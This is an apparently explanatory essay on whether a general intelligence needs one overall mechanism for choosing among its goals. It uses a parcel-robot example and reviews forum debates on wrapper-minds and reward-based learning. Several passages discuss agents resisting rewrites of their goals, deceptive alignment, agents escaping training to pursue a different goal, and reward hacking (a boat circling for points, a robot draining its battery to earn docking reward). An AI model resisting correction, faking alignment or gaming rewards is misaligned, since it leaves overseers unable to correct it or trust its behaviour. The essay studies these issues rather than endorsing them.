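# Does a general intelligence need one overall mechanism for choosing among its goals?

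## Choosing among goals, and three meanings of a single mechanism

A robot that delivers parcels around an office building also has to recharge its battery and keep out of people's way, and it cannot always do all three at once. Researchers call settling such conflicts action selection, or, in Prescott, Bryson and Seth's phrase, deciding "what to do next". Animals face this task too, and roboticists, neuroscientists, economists and philosophers have all written about it. The task grows with the number of things an agent can do. Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives a working definition of a general intelligence as one that could acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. Such an agent would have a very large number of things it might be doing at any moment. People disagree about whether it would need one overall mechanism for choosing among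 its goals, partly because "one overall mechanism" can mean at least three things.

### Two choices for one robot

*Hierarchical Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a simple version of the robot with a three-layer controller. The top layer holds a list of named rooms, looks up the coordinates of the next one and passes them to the middle layer with a time limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards those coordinates, but turns left whenever a front whisker touches something. The bottom layer controls the wheels and reports the robot's position. Together the layers get the robot round the building, although none of them models the whole problem.

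Nothing in that design competes with the list. Suppose the robot now has a battery that runs down, people in its corridors, and brakes, since the textbook's robot cannot stop. It is taking a parcel to room 109 on a low battery when a woman steps out of the lift ahead of it. It has to choose which goal to pursue now: delivering the parcel, reaching the charger or staying clear of the woman. It also has to choose which subsystem to run to pursue that goal. A subsystem is a part with its own skill, goal or learning signal. If the robot heads for the charger, it can plan a route from the map or follow the wall until it sees the dock. The same steering routine serves every destination, so an observer cannot tell the goal just from knowing which routine is running.

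Engineers and neuroscientists both distinguish these choices. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System*, lists adopting goals and selecting actions as separate functions. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, describe a hierarchy in which the highest level sets the general course of action, a middle level selects coordinated movements that serve it, and the lowest selects patterns of muscle activity. This keeps the problem manageable because only the options that serve the current aim have to compete at each level.

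### The basic terms

*Where do goals come from* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal as a set of world states that an agent desires, in a certain situation, to achieve by its own action. "Parcel in room 109" is a goal. The set includes many states, because the corridor lights may be on or off and the temperature may be anything. "Do better" is not a goal under this definition, because no particular state would count as having done it. A dry afternoon for outdoor deliveries is not a goal either, because the robot cannot bring it about.

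A reward is a numerical score for what a learner has just done, and it drives the learner's training. Robohub's *What should a robot do* describes a mail robot that received positive rewards for the behaviour people in a survey had thought most appropriate and negative rewards for the behaviour they had thought least appropriate. When someone was in the way, the favoured behaviour was to talk to them if the mail was urgent and to yield if it was ordinary.

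Before acting, the learner estimates how much reward an option will lead to. This estimate is a learned score, which the technical literature calls a value. A robot whose battery has often run out on the fourth floor may give a low score to taking the lift up there at 20% charge, even though nothing has gone wrong today.

A preference is a stable disposition to choose one option over another, whatever produces that disposition. If the robot can go to either the charger or the post room and reliably goes to the charger first, it prefers the charger. Usage varies between disciplines. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) uses the word more narrowly, for an internal state that represents how much an outcome or act is worth.

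A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's choices maximise their expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a robot's utility function assigns 10 to a parcel delivered on time, 6 to a late parcel, and 0 to being stranded with a flat battery. Charging first is certain to make the parcel late, and delivering first strands the robot with probability *p*. Delivering first is then worth 10(1 − *p*), against 6 for charging, so the robot goes straight to room 109 if *p* is below 0.4 and to the charger if *p* is above it. Traditional economics assumes a chooser much like this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon described this chooser as having a stable system of preferences and the skill to calculate which act reaches the highest attainable point on its preference scale, and noted that recent economics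 had raised great doubts about the model.

The arbiter is whatever part or process determines which goal or subsystem controls behaviour at a given moment. It may be a separate module in the robot's software or the outcome of several subsystems blocking one another, with no module in charge.

### Three things a single mechanism can mean

Someone who says that a general agent needs one overall mechanism may mean a single arbiter, one place that settles all the agent's conflicts. Or the claim may be about a common scale, a single measure on which the agent compares unlike options, such as a prompt delivery and a safe one. The strongest reading is a fixed top-level goal, which decides when the agent uses each of its abilities and which nothing inside the agent can change. (In forum debate an agent built like that goes by the name of wrapper-mind.)

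The robot can have a single arbiter without a common scale for comparing its goals. One module between its subsystems and its wheels could apply three rules in order. If a person is within a metre, the robot stops. Otherwise, if the risk of stranding is above 40%, it goes to the charger. Otherwise, it carries on with the parcel. Every conflict passes through the module, which ranks the three concerns without measuring how much lateness would be worth how much risk.

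Some designers want certain goals to take strict priority over others. In an article from Iowa State University, the researcher Wongpiromsarn argues that no single weight can express the rule that safety comes first, and that combining all goals into one number also obscures why a robot acted as it did. Wongpiromsarn also points out that strict priority gives no guidance when the robot cannot satisfy the top rule, as when a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car and braking may not prevent a collision.

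A system can compare its goals on a common scale without having a fixed top-level goal. Suppose the robot used bids instead of the three rules. Delivering the parcel has a constant bid of 0.6, charging has a bid of one minus the battery's charge, and keeping clear of people has a bid that rises as they get closer. The highest bid controls the wheels. At 70% charge, the bid for charging is 0.3 and loses to the parcel's, but at 30% it is 0.7 and wins. The winner depends on the state of the battery and the corridor, and a learning process can change the bidding rules. If office workers keep complaining, training might raise the bid for keeping clear until the robot stays close to the walls. Redgrave and colleagues describe an animal of this kind that feeds, drinks and flees. The urgency of each behaviour varies with the animal's needs and surroundings, and inheritance and learning both shape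 how the urgencies compare.

Bidding can make the robot switch back and forth between goals, and so can the ordered rules. At 39% charge the robot goes to the dock, charges to 41%, leaves with the parcel, drops back to 39% and returns. Redgrave and colleagues call this dithering. The usual remedy is persistence, a temporary boost to whichever competitor has just won, so that a rival has to beat it by a clear margin.

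The bidding robot's rule of following the highest bid is a procedure for choosing, not a fixed goal, because it doesn't specify a state of the world for the robot to bring about. A robot whose fixed top-level goal was to get parcels delivered would charge only because a robot with a flat battery delivers nothing, and would avoid people only because collisions cause delays and get robots withdrawn from service. If knocking someone over ever sped up the deliveries, nothing else in the robot would count against doing it.

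A hierarchy does not by itself supply such a goal either. In the textbook's robot, the top layer chooses the destination but does not control whether the middle layer turns left at an obstacle. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, reasons that because human goals form a hierarchy, a few goals at the top must be responsible for all behaviour, and the deepest are probably unchangeable. Muraven also recommends building machines with many independent goals that compete. The two claims are compatible because a hierarchy can have several goals at its top, but it then still needs some way to settle conflicts among them.

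### What having one body forces

The robot's wheels cannot turn left and right at once, but detectors of things to reach and detectors of things to avoid have to share them. Redgrave and colleagues begin their account with this conflict. Which acts exclude one another depends on both the body and its surroundings. In *Affording Affordances*, Spurrett (2018) gives the case of a hungry and thirsty creature with one mouth, food on one side of its head and water on the other. Spurrett also observes that standing in a queue and sending an email used to be incompatible. The robot can say "excuse me" while it rolls, so its speaker and wheels could each have their own arbiter, though something may still have to rule out bad combinations, such as announcing a stop while speeding up.

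So an agent with one body always has an arbiter in the thin sense that some process results in one movement, but that process could be located in different places. Redgrave and colleagues compare a fixed order of priority among control layers with two other designs. In one, every competitor inhibits every other until the strongest silences the rest, so no single part of the network is the switch. In the other, each competitor sends a signal to a central switch and gets one back. Mutual inhibition among *n* competitors takes *n*(*n* − 1) connections, while a central switch takes 2*n*. Both designs need six connections for three competitors, but for ten, mutual inhibition needs 90 and a central switch needs 20. This difference is a reason to expect central switches in large systems, but it does not prove that no other arrangement would work.

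How the process works is just as open. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other sea slugs' eggs, but it does not eat its own while laying them. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, explains that the slug releases a hormone during laying that inhibits movement of its mouth. The slug has no representation of what its eggs are worth. The method is crude, because a slug that lays next to other food can't eat that food either, but it settles the conflict. A robot could settle a conflict between charging and moving in the same way if plugging in its charger cut the power to its wheels.

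Part of settling a conflict between goals can even happen outside the agent. *Make Room for Robots* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a delivery robot that rolled towards pedestrians on a Chicago sidewalk. "We instinctively got out of its way," one of them said later. The pedestrians settled who would give way, whatever the robot's software would have done next.

Some theorists draw a stronger conclusion from the bottleneck. *Need there be a common currency for decision-making* (Spurrett, 2009) reviews the claim that options must share a common scale to compete at all. The robot with three ordered rules is a counterexample to the claim as stated, because the parcel and the charger compete for its wheels and no scale compares them. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that an agent with many options and shifting needs will do better if it can compare the options' worth.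 Spurrett takes a similarly modest view, that internal representations of value are a good general solution to the problem, and treats whether they are the only one as a further question.

### As-if descriptions and working parts

The utility function with values 10, 6 and 0 perfectly predicts the choices of the robot that charges once the risk of stranding passes 40%. But the robot may contain none of those numbers, and may instead have one line of code that compares the risk with 0.4. The utility function is then an as-if description, which predicts behaviour without implying that any part of the system works that way. In another robot the three numbers might be a working part, stored in memory where the software reads them and does the multiplication before each trip.

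Spurrett draws this distinction for common scales in general. An "ultimate" currency is a scale that fits the pattern of an agent's choices, and a "proximal" currency is a set of internal states that carry information about value and that the choosing process uses. Biologists often need only an ultimate currency. For example, clutch sizes in many bird species are close to what would maximise the parents' lifetime reproductive success, and biologists can show this without assuming that birds keep a tally of their descendants. A conventional chess program that scores positions and uses the scores to pick a move has a proximal currency.

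The two robots behave alike until something changes. Suppose the parcel is now urgent medicine, and a late delivery is worth 2 instead of 6. Once someone corrects that number in its memory, the calculating robot delivers first as long as 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 2, so at any risk below 80%. The other robot has no such number, and still turns back once the risk reaches 40%. We therefore cannot tell which kind a robot is from how well a model fits its past choices. Testing it in new circumstances can help, as can opening it up and altering the suspected part.

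The same caution applies to goals. Rolf and Asada prove that one can rewrite any reward function as if it measured closeness to a goal. In their formula, the reward for act *a* in context *c* is

−‖*h*(*c*) − *f*(*a*)‖² + *e*₁(*c*) + *e*₂(*a*)

where *h* picks out a goal from the context, *f* gives the outcome of the act, and the last two terms adjust for the context and for the cost of the act. For the robot, *h* might turn "battery low" into the position of the dock, and *f* might give the position where a turn of the wheels would leave it. Since the rewriting always succeeds, its success in a particular case is no evidence that the learner contains a goal. A single arbiter can be an as-if description too: the mutually inhibiting network behaves as though a switch were choosing the strongest competitor, and it has no switch.

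### The three views

Some people think a capable general agent will end up with a single fixed goal, and that anything else it seems to care about will either serve that goal or give way to it. Others think a learned score is enough, because training can teach an agent to estimate well which acts lead to good results, and an agent that follows those estimates needs no overall goal. Still others think many values can share control, each guiding the agent in different circumstances, with no overall goal and perhaps no common scale. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent without a single scale must choose inconsistently, and whether the inconsistency would harm it enough to matter. It is also about whether a learned score is already a goal, and what behaviour could distinguish the two. Brains, built systems with competing parts and language models all provide evidence, but in each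 case a scale or goal might fit the choices without helping to produce them.

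## The view that one fixed goal must sit above everything else

The best-known description of a fixed top-level goal comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who doubts that capable agents need one. In June 2022 nostalgebraist asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, why so many of them assumed that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would optimise for a fixed goal.

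In the picture that nostalgebraist questioned, an AGI has an outermost loop that holds the fixed goal and calls on the AGI's abilities to achieve it. Each ability has a narrower aim. For example, an AGI that wants as many paperclips as possible may also play superb chess, using a routine that looks for winning moves. The loop can start or stop the chess routine, but nothing that happens inside the routine can change the goal. nostalgebraist allowed that an AGI might merely behave as though it had this structure, and asked only whether its preferences would be fixed. A separate argument, from coherence theorems, concerns whether they would be consistent.

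nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, gave agents with this structure their name, and illustrated the fixed goal with a child who loves spaceships. At eighteen the child loves astronautical engineering, and at thirty the theory of spin glasses, a topic in physics. A wrapper-mind would have the thirty-year-old's powers and go on serving the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship, even after it had understood how confused the idea was. Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter, compared it to the tyrannical soul in Plato's *Republic*, where a single desire rules the rest, but noted a difference of emphasis. A wrapper-mind's goal could be a complicated mixture of many things, so long as learning and argument could not change it.

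### The human counterexample

nostalgebraist's main reason for doubt was that humans aren't like this. Our goals often change, and we often let them. We still became far more capable than other apes, apparently through general skills such as planning, which we can turn to almost any purpose. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described someone who wins a chess game, and with it a tournament, then spends the prize money on hiring a car to fetch milk. Planning across so many domains takes general intelligence, nostalgebraist agreed, but it doesn't take one goal that directs the person's whole life.

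If that is right about humans, general intelligence doesn't require a fixed top-level goal, though much more capable agents might still tend to have one. Some readers thought it was wrong about humans. The commenter tailcalled said that human minds do have such a goal, to a good approximation, and suggested that it is homeostasis, or keeping the body fed, warm and safe. Another reader pointed out that people have starved themselves to death for a cause, which makes homeostasis look like one very strong value among others.

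Human goals might also change because something fixed selects them. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes that an agent could choose its goals by a higher-order objective defined by features of the agent itself, not by an outside task. Its example is expected prediction error, roughly how wrong the agent expects its forecasts to be. If that objective never changed, the agent would have something fixed at the top, but the goals it selected would shift as it learned. Darcey, another commenter, raised a similar difficulty using the example of a paperclip maximiser that has to find out from people what a paperclip is. It learns that paperclips hold paper together, so it keeps people and paper in existence, and it makes bigger clips when people start clipping thicker stacks. What it tries to bring about changes even though its instruction is fixed, whereas the frightening wrapper-mind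 has a goal whose content is fixed too.

nostalgebraist cared about the question because an AGI without the structure might be open to persuasion, as people are. That doesn't follow automatically. Donald Hobson imagined a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Its goal can change, but nobody could reason with it.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

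If an agent has a fixed top-level goal, there is a good argument that it would try to keep it. Forum writers often illustrate this with Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he values non-violence now and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

The same reasoning applies to any agent that judges acts by a utility function over future outcomes. It uses its current goal to judge any change to that goal, and a successor with a different goal will usually achieve less of what the current goal calls for. Suppose the parcel robot, whose fixed goal is to get parcels delivered, expects to deliver 40 a day. A technician offers to rewrite its goal so that it spends its afternoons tidying the post room, which would cut its deliveries to 25. The robot refuses. If the technician also offered a second robot that could deliver 20 parcels a day, the total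 would be 45 and the first robot would accept. It protects its goal only because doing so usually gets more parcels delivered.

The argument doesn't cover every agent. The robot with three ordered rules has no reason to resist a rewrite, because none of them concerns its own future choices. An ordinary reinforcement learner can't prevent one, because the training algorithm adjusts it whatever its current scores favour. A learner that understood its situation might be able to avoid this. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model that has its own objective and knows it is in training can behave as though it had the objective its trainers intended, so that training doesn't change its own. This is called deceptive alignment.

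nostalgebraist accepted that an agent with a fixed goal would resist changes to it, but objected that this doesn't explain how an agent would come to have one. Defenders of the view have to answer that separately.

### How training might produce a fixed goal

The most detailed answer is *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022), a forum post by Thane Ruthenis. It concerns any process that improves an agent through many small corrections, all made by the same standard, such as natural selection or gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers in the direction that would have improved its performance. Ruthenis calls the standard R, for the function that assigns rewards. In the discussion, Ruthenis explained that R stands for the natural goal behind the rewards, such as winning the race in a racing game,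 which may differ from the reward signal itself.

Ruthenis claims that a sufficiently strong agent produced in this way would contain an explicit representation of R and pursue only R. Ruthenis concedes that working out consequences is slow, and that heuristics, or rules of thumb, often do just as well in familiar surroundings. A calculator, for example, gets its sums right without having a goal. In more complicated surroundings, an agent could have many values that each apply in certain circumstances and together come close to R.

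But heuristics fail when the surroundings change. Suppose trainers reward the parcel robot whenever a parcel reaches the person named on it. In every training building, people have their own desks, and the robot learns to take each parcel to the room on the label. When it moves to an office where people book a different desk every morning, it leaves parcels beside empty chairs. The trainers could add a rule for that office. Ruthenis argues that any such set of rules will fail to match R in some setting, so only an agent aimed at R itself will keep doing well if training includes enough very different settings, some entirely new to the agent.

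Ruthenis then argues that training would remove every other goal. In some episodes the agent will have few resources or a poor chance of success, and any effort spent on something other than R may make it fail. Training will weaken the distracting goal in proportion to the harm it does. It will also correct an agent that passes up resources it could have used. Training would eventually produce an agent that maximises R at the expense of everything else.

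Ruthenis qualifies this argument in several ways. Gradient descent would probably fail badly at giving an agent exactly the goal its designers intended. Collections of contextual values are a real stage in an agent's development, and development could stop there, as it may have done in humans. Agents would move towards being "clean wrapper-minds" but would not become them. The tendency also comes from training by small corrections, which Ruthenis takes to be how every known intelligence arose, rather than from intelligence itself. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only what a certain way of making agents tends to produce, not that a general intelligence needs a fixed goal.

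The point about changing surroundings is sound in that a fixed list of rules will fail somewhere. The claim that training removes all other goals is much weaker, because training can only remove a goal that lowers the agent's score in situations that occur. If the parcel robot has learned to prefer the left side of the corridor, and this never delays a parcel, training won't remove that preference.

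The supposed drive to gather resources has a similar weakness. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that philosophers examined the broader claim that agents with almost any final goal would seek power. They showed that it still lacked a satisfactory general formalisation and that no formal argument established it. Ruthenis's argument only concerns what is rewarded in training, so it doesn't need the broader claim. But whether an agent learns to gather resources then depends on the training. For example, a parcel robot whose battery lasts all day gains nothing by occupying every charger in the building.

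Other critics doubt that an agent with a single goal could be very capable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents have many values that together filter out the astronomical number of steps that might in theory lead to a goal, and that an AI pursuing only one goal would be confined to a small niche. A commenter on Ruthenis's post doubted that direct optimisation was feasible in rich environments. Ruthenis replied that an agent can plan in outline and leave the details to habit, as a person does when making coffee without planning each hand movement. That seems right. An agent needs shortcuts to narrow its search, but it could use thousands of them to pursue one fixed goal.

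### Whether the agent would pursue R

A commenter on Ruthenis's post pointed out that it had combined two questions: how a trained agent will make decisions, and what it will be motivated to pursue. Training might produce an agent with a fixed top-level goal, but that goal might be something that only accompanied R.

Suppose the parcel robot's only goal is to collect signatures. In training, only the addressee ever signs, so this robot earns exactly as much reward as one whose goal is delivery, and the training process cannot favour either. The two would behave differently in an office where the receptionist will sign for anything. *Deep Learning for Physicists* explains more generally that a model that has to handle a wide variety of inputs may do better by searching for good answers than by memorising one for each situation, which fits Ruthenis's argument. But the objective of its search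 has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. The book compares this to a classifier that tells dogs from cats by the rule that white animals are dogs, which worked on all the pictures it learned from.

Ruthenis answered that a clever enough signature collector would work out what R was and pursue it to get through training, which would make it essentially an R-pursuer. It would stop pretending only in situations unlike those in training, and more varied training would leave fewer of these. The commenter replied that it would still be a signature collector and would abandon the parcels as soon as it could. The commenter has the better case, because we ask about an agent's goal to predict what it will do in new situations, and good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals.

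They also disagreed about how much variety is enough. If training produced a highly capable agent that didn't pursue R, a defender could always say that the settings weren't varied enough or the selection wasn't hard enough. The commenter objected that the claim then amounts to saying that if we select hard enough for an agent that pursues R, we will get one. Ruthenis largely accepted this but defended the idealisation, arguing that each new setting carries information about what R is, and that training with complete variety and no remaining error would single out R. Ruthenis concluded that because real training approximates that ideal, real agents should approximate an agent that pursues R.

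But the information might not end up in the agent's goals. A robot could learn exactly how its trainers calculate rewards, store this as a fact about the world, and use it to avoid correction. An agent can also stop receiving corrections because it has stopped exploring or escaped from training. The commenter added that the necessary variety might take a trillion episodes, and that the agent might have settled on some other goal during the first million and already be able to protect it. In this form the argument is close to a tautology, because it gives no way to tell, before we see the result, whether training was varied enough.

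### What autonomy requires

Ruthenis then dropped the idealisation and restated the argument in terms of autonomy. In a complex enough environment, the heuristics an agent needs won't all fit in its memory. It has to make new ones as it goes along, so training has to build a generator of heuristics into it. When the parcel robot reaches the office with bookable desks, a generator aimed at people might produce the rule "look up where this person is sitting today", while one aimed at rooms might produce a cleverer way of getting into the locked room on the label. Ruthenis concludes that training would push the generator towards R, though it would probably end up aimed at an approximation of it. The generator would also have to rank above the heuristics so that it could suppress any that had stopped working.

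This is a better argument because its test for "varied enough" doesn't depend on R. An environment is varied enough if it exceeds what the agent can store. The argument also ties the claim to general intelligence, which Ruthenis regards as nearly the same thing as the ability to cope with unfamiliar environments.

The commenter agreed that a capable agent would be able to generate new heuristics, but saw no need for the generator to control the agent. An ordinary contextual rule could trigger it. For example, an agent might have a rule that in a strange place it should think about how to get back to a familiar one. The generator would produce a method for getting back, the agent would store it, and the agent's many values would continue to influence its choices as before.

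Ruthenis and the critics argued longest over what the generator would be aimed at. The critics said that an agent's own behaviour affects what training can teach it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a boat that happens to circle in a lagoon early in training scores points there, so it learns to circle. It then rarely reaches the finishing line, so it is rarely rewarded for finishing. Ruthenis replied that such a habit would never become sophisticated. If the rewards were mainly for winning, a boat that always turned one circle before racing would learn to make the circle shorter, not more elaborate. Ruthenis argued that a powerful generator needs a long series of rewarded improvements, which it would get only by serving R.

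The critics answered that skill at solving new problems is useful for almost any aim, so an agent that earned rewards only as a means to something else would practise that skill just as much and get just as good at it. This reply is strong because Ruthenis needs to show that general intelligence requires aiming the generator at R, and has shown at most that doing so would help.

Ruthenis was also ambivalent about how the generator would be built. It might be a fixed wrapper or emerge from a collection of contextual values, but Ruthenis expected something more convoluted than either. In saying so, Ruthenis conceded most of what nostalgebraist had asked about. The argument from autonomy makes it likely that a general agent needs some way of inventing rules for new situations and some standard for judging those rules. The standard could be the current balance among several values, and it could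 change.

### Agents that would stabilise themselves

A fixed goal might instead arise after training, through changes the agent makes to itself. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this answer to nostalgebraist's original question. Bensinger suggested that an agent's goals may start out unstable and become more stable over time, because stable optimisation is better at steering the future. At every moment the agent could see that settling on one goal would be best, although it would disagree with its past and future selves about which goal.

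Bensinger gives the example of Alice, who becomes a werewolf at each full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, so human Alice has reason to chain the werewolf up or find a cure. The two might instead agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals, so that they don't keep undoing each other's work.

The example shows that unstable goals can waste effort, but a fixed goal isn't the only remedy. The robot that kept turning back to its charger at 39% wasted effort in much the same way, and a temporary boost for whichever goal had just won was enough to fix it. Alice's two selves are unusually hostile to each other. The child who loved spaceships had no reason to imprison the adult who would prefer spin glasses. Bensinger's argument works best for agents whose successive goals conflict sharply, and which can foresee the conflict and rewrite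 themselves.

nostalgebraist doubted that stable optimisers really are more powerful. A strong optimiser with nothing to check it tends to make extreme choices, which look excellent by its exact measure and terrible by almost any other. People who train neural networks therefore don't let gradient descent run the whole project. They inspect the result, change the data and start again. Similarly, a good manager doesn't want staff who turn a project into a formal target and ruthlessly maximise it. An AI with changeable goals could understand this danger as well as we do, and would have the same reason not to turn itself into something with a single frozen goal.

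These examples show why someone would hesitate to hand control to an optimiser, which is dangerous because it may be very effective at the wrong thing. They don't show that it would be ineffective. One reader therefore asked the harder question of whether the AI would build such an optimiser if it had all the time and guarantees it wanted.

### Agents that would build a successor

Commenting on *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, Vladimir Nesov agreed that human values don't take the form of a fixed goal, and that the values of sufficiently human-like AGIs probably wouldn't either. But Nesov expected that it would be a good idea for people or those AGIs to eventually build wrapper-minds, which do have fixed goals, to manage the universe for them. On this view, the earliest AGIs could be as changeable as we are, and agents with fixed goals would still shape the distant future.

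This claim doesn't imply that a general intelligence needs a fixed goal. If Nesov is right, the builders are themselves general intelligences without one.

The prediction also depends on what the builders care about. Nesov appeals to astronomical waste, the value lost if nobody uses the universe's resources as efficiently as possible, and says that never building a wrapper-mind would be "not impossible, merely impossibly sad". It would be sad only for agents that want a great deal from the universe, so an agent content with a modest amount has much less reason to build one. The argument also assumes that wrapper-minds are the best means of achieving goals, which Alex Turner, an AI researcher, doubted. He asked why consistent decisions should imply a wrapper-mind, and why anyone should expect a single goal to be active in every situation when nobody had observed one. Nesov answered that the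 original comment had set out the standard reasons without endorsing their relevance.

Someone could deliberately build a wrapper-mind with the right parts. The commenter lc sketched a program that asks an oracle which command would lead to the most paperclips, runs the command and asks again. Quintin Pope, who argues that trained agents have many contextual values, agreed that this would work if the oracle already knew how to pursue any goal, but doubted that training produces such an oracle. He thought a system trained to pursue many goals well would, by default, have many goals of its own, and that it would be hard to replace them all with one.

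The builders would also have to be willing to freeze their values, but nostalgebraist's thirty-year-old would be glad that nobody had done this to them at the age of eight. Nesov suggested that the fixed goal could be a process in which a civilisation works out what it wants. Like Darcey's paperclip learner, an agent with that goal would have a fixed instruction whose content was not yet settled.

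A fixed goal might not even need a separate agent to carry it. The commenter interstice thought that a mature civilisation would probably act like a wrapper-mind, but that it could do so because many human-like minds had struck a bargain. A fixed goal could describe the civilisation's behaviour equally well without being stored anywhere in it. Similarly, in classical physics, we can calculate a ball's path from the forces on it at each moment, or by finding the path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, and get the same answer.

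## The view that a learned score can do the choosing

An agent can behave as though it served one goal without storing that goal anywhere, if it learns which actions turn out well and keeps choosing them. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents with rewards, is based on this idea, and some of its leading researchers think it could be enough to produce a general intelligence.

### How a score becomes a preference

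Suppose the parcel robot keeps one number for each thing it can do when its battery is low. Every number starts at 0. After each attempt, the robot updates the number for the act it has just tried:

V becomes V + *a*(*r* − V)

Here V is the learned score, *r* is the reward just received, and *a* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The difference *r* − V is how much better or worse the act turned out than predicted, and the robot adds a fraction *a* of that difference to the score.

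Let *a* be 0.5, and suppose the trainers give a reward of 2 whenever the robot docks on a low battery. The first docking raises the score from 0 to 0 + 0.5(2 − 0) = 1. The second raises it to 1 + 0.5(2 − 1) = 1.5, and the third to 1.75. Each docking halves the gap between the score and 2, so after *n* dockings the score is 2(1 − 0.5ⁿ), which approaches 2.

The robot can also ignore its battery and keep delivering. The trainers give 1 if the parcel arrives, and −1 if the battery runs out and somebody has to fetch the robot. On the first attempt the robot is lucky and the parcel arrives, so the score for delivering rises to 0.5. The battery then runs out on the next two attempts, which lowers the score first to 0.5 + 0.5(−1 − 0.5) = −0.25 and then to −0.625.

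| Attempts at each act | Score for docking when low | Score for delivering when low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −0.625 |

If the robot takes the act with the higher score, it will now dock whenever its battery is low. So it has a preference, which consists of two scores and a rule for comparing them. Nothing in the robot represents a charged battery or a parcel in room 109. If it had a second pair of scores for when the battery is full and docking earns nothing, it would learn to deliver in that case. Someone watching it might say that it wants to deliver parcels and charges in order to do so, but that would be an as-if description.

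The robot had to try both acts to get this far. If it had always taken the act with the higher score, a single docking would have put docking ahead by 1 to 0, and the robot might never have tried delivering. Designers therefore usually make a learner try other acts now and then.

This robot has an arbiter, because it chooses by comparing scores, and a common scale, because it measures both acts in units of reward. It has no fixed top-level goal. However, the trainers decided how bad a stranding is compared with a missed delivery when they chose the numbers 2, 1 and −1. The robot learned only how much of that reward each act tends to bring.

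### Rewards that arrive late

The rule above only credits the act that immediately precedes a reward. To reach the dock, the robot may first have to take the lift to the ground floor, which earns nothing. Temporal-difference learning handles this by counting the score of the next act as part of the result:

V becomes V + *a*(*r* + γV′ − V)

V is now the score of the act just taken, V′ is the score of the act the robot takes next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count less the later it comes.

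Let γ be 0.9. On the first trip, the robot takes the lift and then docks. The lift's score stays at 0 because docking has no score yet, and docking's score then rises to 1. On the second trip, the lift's score becomes 0 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.45. By the third trip, docking has a score of 1.5, so the lift's score rises to 0.9. The lift now has a score even though taking it has never brought a reward. On a longer route, the scores would spread backwards one step at a time.

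Delayed reward also exposes a flaw in the trainers' scheme. The trainers rewarded docking only because it helps with deliveries. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy explain in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. This robot earns 2 for docking on a low battery and only 1 for a delivery, so it may learn to run its battery down on purpose.

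### One reward for every ability

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents the most ambitious version of the view. It hypothesises that we can understand every ability that makes up intelligence as a means of maximising reward. Its example is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. To stay fed, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. This requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence, but not a separate goal for each.

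Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may hardly matter. Suppose an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation. In a world as complicated as ours, many simple rewards would require much the same abilities.

Their main example of this happening in practice is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go. Earlier researchers had used separate methods for openings, tactics and endgames, and had found the results very hard to combine. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all these skills together, as well as subtler ones such as playing safe when ahead.

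A serious argument for a single scale is that it spares the designer from working out how the agent's abilities fit together, which would be necessary if each ability had its own goal. When all the abilities develop because they bring in the same reward, the agent learns when to use each one as part of learning the ability itself.

Silver and colleagues also explain why the agent would have to keep learning. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa and faced polar bears or lions, and no brain could hold in advance everything that every possible life would require. Thane Ruthenis used a similar premise about limited memory to argue for a built-in generator of heuristics aimed at one goal. Silver and colleagues infer only that the agent must be able to adapt to the life it has.

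Their hypothesis is less informative about the inside of an agent than it may appear. It concerns how we can understand behaviour, and they say that it is neutral about how the agent works. They accept that one could design a reward to produce any behaviour, but they make the stronger claim that intelligence would arise from rewards that nobody had designed for that purpose. Even so, a squirrel whose behaviour minimises hunger may have no representation of that single goal, which belongs to the problem the squirrel solves.

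Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful reinforcement learners in rich environments will in practice become generally intelligent, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take. AlphaZero could play Go against itself repeatedly, with a clear result each time, whereas a pebble collector can't found a thousand corporations to see which ones succeed. They allow the collector to plan with a model of the world, which would help, but then much of the choosing depends on the model as well as on stored scores.

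Later AI systems have also relied on more than reward. Large language models first learn to predict human text, and developers then train them further with rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observe that even after this training, the models' behaviour seems to depend a lot on what they learned from text. The reply *Scalar reward is not enough* also disputes the claim that a single number can express everything a general agent should care about.

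### Scoring thoughts instead of acts

People can choose between plans they have never tried, so they can't rely only on a table of scores for familiar acts. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make brain-like AI safe, proposes a more flexible design in which the agent scores thoughts.

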